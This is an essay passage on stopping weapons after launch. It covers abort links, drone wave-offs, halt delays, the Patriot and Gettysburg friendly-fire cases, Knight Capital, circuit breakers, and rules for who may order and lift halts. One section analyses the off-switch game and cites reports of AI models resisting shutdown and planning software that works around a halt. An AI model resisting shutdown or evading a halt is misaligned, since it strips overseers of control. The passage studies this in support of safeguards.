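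Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that former senator Sam Nunn proposed in 2001 that nuclear states fit their missiles with self-destruct devices, as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence. Mosher included a version that works in mid-flight among steps to take within five to seven years, after consultations with Russia. Early in the Biden administration, Moniz and Nunn called in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* for a new safety review to re-examine the devices. Congress had ordered such a review by 2022, and it ended in 2024. NTI reports that Congress received a briefing but does not report the reviewers' conclusions.

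Allen and Levin want an abort link on Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III. It would work during the ascent and the long coast through space. In the last minute, hot ionised gas around the warhead blocks radio signals, leaving only a few seconds before detonation. They argue that officials underestimate how well modern encryption can protect the link if nobody has tampered with the electronics. Encryption is much better than in Power's day, but it cannot by itself stop a trusted person from misusing a code, and Power was worried about people with inside knowledge.

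### Stopping conventional weapons in flight

Armed forces have accepted in-flight aborts much more readily for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. If an enemy steals the abort code for a conventional missile, the country that launched it loses one missile rather than its nuclear deterrent. Conventional strikes also need to be aborted far more often, because targets move, civilians appear, and the laws of war can require an attacker to call off a strike.

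| Weapon | Time in which it can be stopped | What the operator must see | What happens to the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Minutes of circling, then until the last seconds of the dive | The target and anyone near it, through the munition's camera | It stays on board for another attack or a crash elsewhere |
| Cruise missile with a two-way link | Up to about two hours | Recent information about the target, usually from other sensors | It goes to another target or comes down somewhere harmless |
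| Laser-guided missile | Up to about half a minute | The civilians, and empty ground within the missile's reach | It explodes on the empty ground |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The American Switchblade 300 has a wave-off function that lets the operator cancel the dive. The drone then climbs away and circles again, ready to attack the same target or another one. The camera shows more detail as the drone gets closer, so the operator may recognise a child or a friendly uniform only a few seconds before impact.

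After a wave-off, the drone is still in the air with its explosive. The Switchblade's battery lasts roughly 15 to 20 minutes, and the drone is not built to land for reuse, so the operator has to find a safe place for it to come down. Israel's Rotem, a small armed quadcopter, can fly back and land, but the people who collect it have to trust that its fuse is safe again.

Cruise missiles give controllers much more time to intervene. The Block IV version of the US Navy's Tomahawk flies about 1,600 kilometres at roughly 880 kilometres per hour. Controllers can use its satellite link to send it to one of several stored targets or to new coordinates, or make it circle while they decide. Its camera can send back still pictures, but a warning that refugees are in the target building is more likely to come from a drone or from someone on the ground. Diverting the missile does not make its 450-kilogram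 warhead harmless, because the missile cannot land and must still come down somewhere.

Nobody can redirect the Anglo-French Storm Shadow missile or order it to self-destruct after launch, because it has no data link. If it cannot identify its target and the risk to the surroundings is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose beforehand. Commanders cannot use this feature to abort a strike if they learn after launch that they picked the wrong building.

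A laser-guided missile such as the Hellfire homes in on a laser spot that the aircraft's crew or soldiers on the ground hold on the target. If civilians appear, the crew can move the spot to empty ground, and the missile will follow it. Switching the laser off would be worse, because the missile would fly on and might still land close to the target.

The missile needs time to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it can move 90 metres off its original path in the last three seconds before impact, but only 10 metres in the last second (half the acceleration times the square of the time left). Ten metres will not protect people from the blast and fragments. It therefore helps to pick empty ground to divert the missile to before firing, though in a crowded city there may be none within reach.

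Many weapons cannot be recalled or aborted once fired. An artillery shell has no receiver for an abort command and usually no steering, and the Javelin anti-tank missile guides itself after launch.

### What makes a weapon stoppable

To be recalled or aborted, a weapon must still be in the air after someone has noticed the problem, decided to stop the attack and sent the order. The communication link must also last that long. Some versions of Israel's Spike missile trail an optical fibre, which an enemy cannot jam, but the fibre can snap and its length limits the missile's range. The link matters less for a weapon that turns back unless it receives an order to continue, because losing the link also stops the attack.

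The weapon then needs a safe place to go, or a way to become inert wherever it is, as some mines and torpedoes do automatically. Making the warhead inert is better for most drones over a town, since a small drone that falls without exploding does far less harm than one that explodes in the next street. Frankel rejected disarming as the only method because a nuclear enemy would demand proof that the missile was disarmed before it arrived. An army that calls off a conventional strike rarely has to prove it within minutes, so a reliable way to disarm the warhead in flight may be enough.

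Armed drones are among the easiest weapons to stop after launch because they are slow, many can circle, and some can return to base. But calling off an attack also depends on someone watching the drone's camera. If one operator supervises forty drones, most of them may dive at their targets with nobody watching their video.

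## How quickly a halt can take effect

A person with the authority to stop an attack can still give the order too late. *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*, a US military news report from DVIDS, describes a ground controller who was distracted and slow to notice that a pilot had aimed at an observation post. He radioed "abort" as soon as he noticed, but the bombs had already left the aircraft.

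### Four sources of delay

After a fault begins, someone has to notice it, decide to stop the force and send the order, and then the weapons have to act on it. If the force attacks at a steady rate, the harm is roughly:

attacks after the fault begins = attacks per minute × total delay in minutes

Suppose a group of armed drones starts attacking the wrong vehicles, one every 10 seconds, and a halt needs five minutes to take effect. The drones would make 30 attacks in that time. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of the delay.

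| Stage | What happens | Time | Attacks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor realises that the drones are hitting civilian trucks | 180 seconds | 18 |
| Decide | She checks with headquarters, which agrees to a halt | 90 seconds | 9 |
| Send | The order travels through the control station and a relay aircraft | 20 seconds | 2 |
| Act | The drones verify the order and break off | 10 seconds | 1 |

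Halving the time it takes to notice the fault would prevent nine attacks, compared with one for doubling the speed of the radio link. Engineers can measure and shorten the last two stages, but the first two depend mostly on people.

The estimate counts every attack, including any that hit legitimate targets. It is too low if weapons already in flight cannot abort, and too high if the force runs out of ammunition. The rate is for the whole force, so twice as many drones do twice the damage in the same five minutes. The rate hardly matters for a single mistaken shot, which a halt can stop only if it takes less time than the shot does.

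### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), who worked on such systems for more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. An operator can also abort the missile in flight. Patriot units still shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

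On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer the system's electronic "friend or foe" query because its transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

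The crew had a minute, which was plenty of time to hold fire, but they saw no reason to. The Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and they followed the rules for self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. By Hawley's account, an officer at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no enemy missile to intercept, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and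 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries had reported the same supposed missile within seconds of each other, which made everyone more confident that it was real. The second check failed in both accounts, because an ambiguous phrase removed it in Hawley's and because the second battery made the same mistake as the first in Central Command's.

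An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command said the case warranted no disciplinary action.

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in that campaign. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, since these often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. The restriction made another failed halt less likely but made the batteries more likely not to fire under a real attack. That risk was serious because the Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. But coalition aircraft had made some 41,000 flights in the same airspace, and the board recommended giving operators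 more control.

The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley found that the Army had not made training much longer, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Five minutes on the Gettysburg

Even an explicit warning may not produce a quick halt. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for enemy missiles and fired at them in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived. The ship's officers had to stop an attack already under way, as they would with an automated force, although people chose to fire these shots.

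The crew of USS Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire when the ship shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a radio call from around the time of the first shot: "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

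The Gettysburg fired only two missiles, so the slow response did limited damage. An automated force attacking every 10 seconds would have made almost 30 attacks in the same time. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the type of combat system the ship uses and started 15 training initiatives.

### A gun that nobody could have stopped

On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the Lohatla training centre. The gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and shot along the line. The defence minister told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

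Reports disagree about how long the gun fired. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives an eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. One barrel of this type fires roughly nine shots a second, so 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds. An early press story, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described an officer trying to stop the gun as it fired hundreds of shells. That does not fit the minister's account, in which nobody had time to intervene.

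The gun was in manual mode at the time of the accident, and the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, although the accident is sometimes presented as a robot turning on its owners. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar pin failure in another country.

Richard Young, a defence technology expert, told Engelbrecht that the gun appeared to lack its end-stops, which would have blocked the barrel from swinging out of its permitted arc and cut the mount's power. If Young was right, a simple piece of metal could have prevented deaths that happened too quickly for any halt order to prevent. A weapon that can do its full damage within two seconds needs its limits in place before anyone fires it.

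### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had far more time and still failed to stop its own software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened.

- **Before that day:** A technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 and which no longer recognised when a customer's order was complete.
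- **8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began sending emails that mentioned the old function. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened but did not act on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.
- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened, and the server began sending orders over and over. Senior staff saw a huge position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from.
- **During the next 45 minutes:** Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started making the same mistake.

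Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The company lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of delay in stopping it.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the trades. Halting first would have cost the firm much less, even if the alarm had been false. Armed forces can also halt first and diagnose later with attacking drones, but not with a ship's guns while the ship is under missile fire.

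### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Other rules pause trading in individual shares.

A pause in trading sometimes calms a market. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, found that selling pressure eased in those seconds and prices soon began to recover. But many individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept collapsing.

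China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Because the two limits were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell before the second one locked them in. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it.

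The wider American limits worked better in March 2020. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days, and prices never fell as far as the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market, but it was judging its own industry's safeguard, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the pauses. A pause seems to help when it gives people time to find out what is happening, and to do harm when they can see it coming and gain by acting first.

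### Would circuit breakers work in war?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, worries about a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other and escalate faster than people can control. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers. He mainly proposes keeping a person in the decision to attack instead, so that a machine cannot repeat a mistake indefinitely. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also draws on the 2010 crash to argue for circuit breakers in military AI.

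The obvious objection to a halt is that the enemy will keep fighting. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but nobody has that power over two opposing armies, and a side that stops alone lets the other attack without return fire. Scharre himself stresses the pressure to keep up. In an introduction to an interview with him, Rodriguez quotes the former deputy defense secretary Bob Work, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals adopted machines whose decisions he described as "bad, but they're faster". A magnet effect is also possible. If both sides knew that a certain number of attacks would trigger a pause, each might rush to fire its best weapons before the pause began.

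This objection is decisive against a breaker that stops a whole force from firing in battle, but much weaker against one that limits only a force's own offensive attacks. Suppose planners expect no more than six attacks in an hour and set the drones to stop choosing targets after 12 attacks. At one attack every 10 seconds, the breaker would trip after two minutes and prevent 18 of the 30 attacks in the earlier example. Defensive weapons would keep working. Knight needed a similar check, one that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders coming in.

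Such a limit would catch many faults in a country's own software. It would not end an escalation in which both forces are working as designed. That would take an agreement between the two sides, and even a truce may not prevent every exchange of fire. The limit would not have saved the Tornado either, because the battery's mistake was its first shot.

### Can a supervisor step in?

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can intervene in time. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system can quickly return to human control, but Hawley doubts that a person can take over that quickly. After the 2003 accidents, the Army general in charge of air defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

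People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. When a machine does most of the work, they also lose practice and take longer to understand a situation when something goes wrong. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

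Supervisors may also notice a problem and still defer to the machine. Jensen and Sharp argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that this hesitation will grow as machines prove more accurate, because people will doubt their own judgment whenever it differs from the machine's. They want armies to encourage intervention but also to hold people responsible for overriding a machine without justification. Fear of punishment would probably make supervisors even slower to intervene, at least when the order is only to pause an attack.

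Experiments support the worry about deference to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), volunteers in a simulation decided whether people seen from a drone were enemies or civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not trained soldiers, and training may matter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft and found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew more did so less.

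Other research is more encouraging about workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of a person directing over 100 drones and ground robots in field exercises, and found that it reached overload only about 3% of the time. But a supervisor with a comfortable workload can still fail to notice one drone attacking the wrong truck.

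Training has limited value if a weapon gives its supervisor too little time or information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends that the military certify weapons before awarding contracts. Certification could usefully include planting faults without warning in exercises and timing how long ordinary crews take to stop the weapon. Multiplying that time by the rate of attack would give an estimate of the harm.

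### When software would accept an off switch

The software could add to the delay. A program that plans attacks might work around a halt if being switched off would keep it from its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows when a program would have no reason to do this.

In the game, a program is considering an action worth some amount U to a person, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the program off. If the person always judges correctly, every harmful action becomes a zero. Waiting is then better than the other two choices if

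E[max(U, 0)] > max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the program considers possible. The condition holds whenever the program thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a planning program gives a strike on a convoy an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30, because the trucks may carry refugees. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting for a supervisor who blocks the strike only when it would be harmful is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the program does better by leaving its halt switch enabled.

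Real supervisors make mistakes, and if this one chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which beats acting only if e is below about 43%. A program that assigns a 99% probability to the strike being good would defer only to a supervisor who is wrong less than about 3% of the time, so an overconfident program would probably not defer to a tired officer.

The basic game also ignores any loss from waiting. If waiting lowers the payoff by 7 because the convoy may escape, waiting for even a perfect supervisor yields only 1, and the program does better to strike. Time pressure therefore weakens both human supervision and the program's incentive to accept a halt.

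The result also assumes that the program is trying to do what the person wants but is uncertain what that is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that the incentive can disappear if programmers specify the program's values or beliefs incorrectly. Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, reported in 2025 that some AI models had resisted shutdown in its tests. Both findings add to the case for a halt channel that bypasses the planning software.

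## Why stopping may need fewer approvals than launching

Each approval a halt order needs delays the halt. In the earlier example of drones attacking civilian trucks, the supervisor spent 90 seconds getting headquarters to agree to a halt, and the drones made nine more attacks in that time. If she had been allowed to stop them herself, she could have prevented most of those attacks.

The argument for requiring fewer approvals to stop an attack than to start one is that nobody can undo a wrongful attack, while a wrongful pause often causes only a delay. If drones stop searching a road because of a false report of refugees, they can resume once someone finds that the road is clear. But some pauses also do permanent damage, and mistaken pauses will be more common if more people can order them.

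### Cease-fire, check firing and abort

Armed forces already apply this asymmetry in training. *FM 23-65*, a US Army machine-gun manual, requires a unit to get clearance from range control and have an officer or sergeant check every gun before firing. Once firing starts, anyone who notices an unsafe condition must immediately call "cease fire", and only the officer in charge can order firing to resume. The Tronsrue Marksmanship Center's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* likewise lets anyone at a West Point shooting range call a cease-fire.

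The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) makes ordering a cease-fire the duty of a range safety officer, who normally has no other job during the exercise and can be far junior to the officer in charge. When a battalion holds a combined live-fire exercise, the officer in charge must be at least a major, but a sergeant first class can serve as safety officer and stop the firing. Starting the firing requires the safety officer's checks, the judgment of the officer in charge and final clearance from range control.

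Artillery and naval gunners, who often cannot see their targets, stop firing on the command "check firing". According to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, instructions for a simulator that trains people to direct naval guns, anyone can give this command when a situation becomes unsafe, and the ship stops firing at once.

Similar rules already cover some armed robots. *Range Safety* (2025), which the US defence industry association NDIA wrote for a live-fire demonstration, requires two remote shutdown switches for each robot, one for the operator and one for the range safety officer.

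All these rules come from training or demonstrations, where a needless stop wastes a few minutes. The Army and Marine Corps regulation is only advisory for units in combat. Close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies who are close to friendly troops, is better evidence of what armed forces will accept under fire, because a needless abort can leave those troops in serious danger.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) sets out what has to happen before a pilot may attack:

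1. A controller, usually on the ground with the troops, describes the target and gives its position and elevation.
2. The pilot repeats the position, the elevation and any restrictions.
3. The two confirm that they mean the same target.
4. The controller checks that the commanders responsible still approve.
5. The controller clears the pilot to release the weapon.

One radio call is enough to stop an air attack. After the pilot announces the final run towards the target, everyone else has to stay off the radio until the controller clears or aborts the attack. The manual's one exception is an abort, which "anyone can and should call" whenever they think it necessary.

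The pilot and controller can agree on an abort code beforehand. The pilot reads out a group of letters, and the controller looks up the matching reply but does not transmit it. To abort the attack, the controller says "abort" followed by the reply letter, three times. If they have not agreed on a code, the controller only has to say "abort" three times. A code makes it harder for an enemy on the same frequency to call off the attack, but a soldier who sees children near the target may not know the letter needed to stop it.

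### Two votes to launch a missile, four refusals to block it

Nuclear launch procedures also require several people to act. Wiese's Air Force article about the Minuteman III missile, *The myth of the big red button*, explains that the two members of a crew have to turn their keys and switches simultaneously to send one "launch vote". Either member can therefore block the crew's vote. The missile needs votes from two crews to launch.

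These rules apply to carrying out the order. The president alone decides whether to give it, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* points out.

It is also much harder to block a launch than the two-person rule suggests. A squadron has five launch control centres, each with one crew on duty, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*. If a launch needs k votes out of n, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, so with two votes needed out of five, four crews have to refuse. Wiese confirms that several centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. If all the underground crews were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio.

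The Minuteman system thus makes it difficult both to launch without authorisation and to stop an authorised launch. The difficulty of stopping fits the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, because an enemy might doubt that a retaliatory strike would come if one or two reluctant crews could block it.

People approve an automated force's activation, not each of its attacks, so they have no veto once the force is active. If two people had to approve each drone attack, either could block it by refusing, provided that nobody could replace the one who refused. Without such a rule, an army that wants someone to be able to stop an active force has to create that authority separately.

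### How sure should someone be before stopping?

Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability p that an operation is wrongful. If it is wrongful and continues, it does harm H. If it is proper and she stops it anyway, the needless stop costs C. Continuing has an expected cost of pH and stopping one of (1 − p)C, so she should stop it when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

The greater the harm compared with the cost of stopping, the less evidence she needs.

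In the example of the drones searching a road for enemy vehicles, suppose the officer judges that attacking a group of refugees would be 49 times as bad as letting a column of supply trucks escape. Then C is 1, H is 49, and the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If she hears an unconfirmed report of refugees and gives it a 10% chance of being true, she should stop the drones.

Suppose an air defence battery is protecting a base during a missile raid, and an object on its screen is either a missile that would kill 38 people on average or a friendly aircraft carrying two people. Firing would be wrongful if the object is the aircraft, so H is 2 and C is 38, assuming the battery hits whatever it fires at. The threshold is 38/40, so the battery's crew should hold fire only if they are more than 95% sure that the object is the aircraft.

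An air defence crew can apply a high threshold and still hold fire on most of what it sees. In Iraq in 2003, friendly flights in the Patriots' airspace vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so a crew had good reason to assume that an unidentified object was friendly until it had strong evidence otherwise.

An officer in a control station will not have time for this arithmetic, and people will disagree about how to weigh an ally's soldiers against foreign civilians. The formula is more useful in advance, when planners decide how readily crews should stop each type of weapon.

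It also shows why a pause is easier to justify than a cancellation. Suppose a two-minute pause loses a tenth of the attack's value, because most of the trucks will still be within reach afterwards. C falls from 1 to 0.1, and the threshold from 2% to about 0.2%. Even a very doubtful report then justifies a pause, and the officer can use the two minutes to check it.

### How many people should have to agree?

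A force could give several people, called stop-holders, the authority to halt an operation. Its rules might let any one of them do so, or require k of the n stop-holders to agree.

Suppose there are five. Each would stop a wrongful operation in time with a probability of 0.8, and would mistakenly stop a proper one with a probability of 0.01. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them stops a wrongful operation is

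1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%.

If two have to agree, the case in which exactly one acts no longer counts, so the chance is

1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 99.3%.

Doing the same with 0.01 in place of 0.8 gives the chance of a false halt.

| Rule | Stops a wrongful operation | Stops a proper operation |
|---|---|---|
| One person acting alone | 80% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 99.3% | 0.1% |
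| Any three of five | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| All five | 33% | almost never |

Letting any two of five stop-holders halt an operation is better on both counts than relying on a single stop-holder. Requiring everyone's consent is the worst rule for stopping a wrongful operation, though a cautious organisation might be tempted to apply it to any momentous decision.

The choice between one of five and two of five is less obvious. If 100 of 10,000 operations were wrongful, letting any one person stop an operation would catch on average 0.64 more wrongful operations than requiring two, but would also cause about 475 more needless stops. That is worthwhile only if missing a wrongful operation is more than about 740 times as bad as a needless stop. This may well be true if the stop makes one drone circle for a minute, but it is unlikely if the stop switches off a brigade's air defences.

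These figures don't include the time it takes to find a second person. If drones are attacking every 10 seconds and the second person takes a minute to respond, six more attacks happen during the wait. One way to avoid this is to let the first person pause the drones immediately and require a second person to extend the pause.

### When stop-holders make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that stop-holders judge independently, but they may all be looking at the same video or relying on the same intelligence report.

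Suppose that in 10% of wrongful operations the shared video shows nothing suspicious, so nobody stops them. In the other 90%, each person independently decides to stop the operation with a probability of about 0.89. Each person still stops 80% of wrongful operations overall, but the group stops only 90%, even if any one member can stop an operation alone. The group's failure rate therefore rises from 0.03% to 10%, and adding a hundred more people who watch the same video would not help.

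Shared information also increases false halts. If a convincing but false report reaches all five stop-holders in 0.5% of proper operations, a rule that requires two of them to agree will allow false halts at least that often, instead of 0.1% of the time. Patriot batteries had this problem in 2003 when they reported the same nonexistent missile, although their agreement led to shots instead of a halt.

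Pressure can have the same effect as bad information. Five officers who report to the same impatient general may all hesitate to stop an operation. If stopping it could harm their careers, each may also wait for someone else to do it, so giving more people the power to stop it could make each of them less likely to act.

If several people can order a halt, an army can make their judgments more independent by giving them different sources of information and different bosses. One might watch the video, another might track how fast the force is attacking, and a third might be in contact with aid workers who know where civilians are moving. The safety officer on a firing range, who has no other duties, is also a useful model.

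### What a needless stop can cost

A halt is reversible only to the extent that the enemy does not use the pause. On 24 May 1940, German tanks advancing on Dunkirk halted on Hitler's orders for about two days. The British and French used the time to strengthen their defences, and more than 300,000 Allied soldiers escaped by sea. Historians disagree about how much the halt contributed to the escape, but the Germans could not recover the lost time by resuming their advance.

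A halt can also abandon people who depend on the force. Air strikes in Bosnia in the 1990s needed approval from both the United Nations and NATO, so either could prevent one. When Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica in July 1995, air support came late, and it stopped after the attackers threatened to kill captured Dutch peacekeepers. The attackers then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. More air strikes might not have saved the town, but the case shows that withholding force is not always the cautious choice.

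Stop authority could help someone seize power. An officer planning a coup could halt the drones that protect the government while troops loyal to the plotters move in, and would not need launch authority to do so. If any one of five people can order the halt, the plotters have to recruit only one of them or steal one person's codes. Requiring two people makes this harder. Abolishing stop authority, however, might leave the government unable to stop a commander who turned the drones against it.

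Frequent false halts also reduce trust. In the example with 100 wrongful operations in 10,000, letting any one of five people stop an operation would produce about 585 halts, roughly five out of six of them false. Requiring two people would reduce this to about 109 halts, with one in eleven false.

An automated weapon would still stop promptly after a hundred needless halt orders, but its crew might take the orders less seriously. They might reactivate the weapon without looking for a fault, or ask engineers to add a delay or a confirmation screen to the halt switch. Those added steps would bring back the approvals that letting many people stop the weapon was supposed to remove.

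Punishing people for ordering needless stops would make such stops rarer, but it would also make people slower to order a stop when something is wrong. The machine-gun manual requires individuals to call "cease fire" when they notice an unsafe condition. An army could adopt the same rule for brief halts and discipline people only for halts ordered in bad faith.

### Wide authority over small halts

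The objections are strongest against halts that last for hours or stop many units at once. That favours a graded system, in which many people can order a small, brief halt but only a few can order a large or long one.

| Halt | Who can order it | How long it lasts | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | Anyone who can reach the control station | Until someone clears a new attack on that target | The controller |
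| One unit's offensive weapons | Any one of the unit's stop-holders | Ten minutes, unless a second stop-holder extends it | The unit's commander, with a safety officer's agreement |
| All offensive weapons in a region | Any two of five stop-holders with different sources | Six hours, unless the regional command extends it | The regional commander, with a safety officer's agreement |
| The whole force, including air defence | The most senior leaders jointly | Until they end it | The same leaders, unit by unit |

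Which offices should have the power to order the regional and whole-force halts is a constitutional question as much as a military one.

The greater drawbacks of larger halts do not alone justify the grading, because a fault that affects the whole force also causes more harm than a fault in one unit. C and H may both grow a hundredfold, which would leave the threshold C/(C + H) unchanged.

Halting a whole force may need more approvals than halting one unit. Someone who sees a drone attack the wrong truck has good evidence about that drone and perhaps its unit, but little about units elsewhere. The danger of a halt can also grow faster than the number of units it stops. If one unit stops, its neighbours can cover for it, but nobody can cover for a whole force. A spy or plotter also has much more to gain from halting the whole force than from halting one unit.

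Several local halts can be evidence for a wider one. If stop-holders in three units independently report attacks on civilians within a few minutes of each other, a faulty software update is a more likely explanation than three separate mistakes. The system could then automatically pause the offensive weapons of every unit with the same software. The reports would have to come from different sources, or one false rumour could set off the wider pause.

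A saboteur might keep a unit out of action by ordering one ten-minute halt after another, so a second person should have to approve repeated halts as well as extensions. Halts to air defence weapons need even tighter limits. A gun crew may have to hold fire for a few seconds while a friendly helicopter passes, but that pause should end automatically, because an attack could kill the crew before they reactivate the gun.

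### Who may restart the force?

A halt may achieve almost nothing if the commander who launched the attack disagrees and can restart it immediately. But if only the person who ordered the halt can end it, the force may stay out of action because that person is dead, mistaken or out of contact.

Existing procedures assign the restart decision differently. The machine-gun manual gives it to the officer in charge, regardless of who called the cease-fire. In naval gunfire, the person who called "check firing" has to cancel it, which makes sense because that person knows what the danger was. At Fort Knox (2025), an Army post in Kentucky, only the officer in charge of a range can ask to change its training status, and the post's range staff have to grant permission before live firing starts.

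The Fort Knox arrangement seems the best model for an automated force. The commander would ask to restart, and a safety officer outside the commander's unit would agree once someone had checked the reason for the halt. If a brief halt expires without an extension, the commander could restart without the safety officer's agreement, but offensive weapons should not reactivate automatically.

A restart also has to specify what the weapons may attack. In close air support, a pilot usually needs fresh clearance to attack again, but under the loosest type of control, the pilot can keep attacking until the standing permission ends. Similarly, if an operator calls off a drone's dive at a truck because a child is nearby, the drone may pick the same truck a minute later unless the abort also removes it from the list of permitted targets.

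In an emergency, the commander may need to override the safety officer's halt, for example if enemy forces attack while the unit is stopped. The system should allow this but record who did it and their stated reason. Fort Knox already records all communications with its firing desk for use in accident investigations. A commander who expects investigators to read the reason is less likely to override a halt just because it is inconvenient.

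## Which public institutions could order a force to stop

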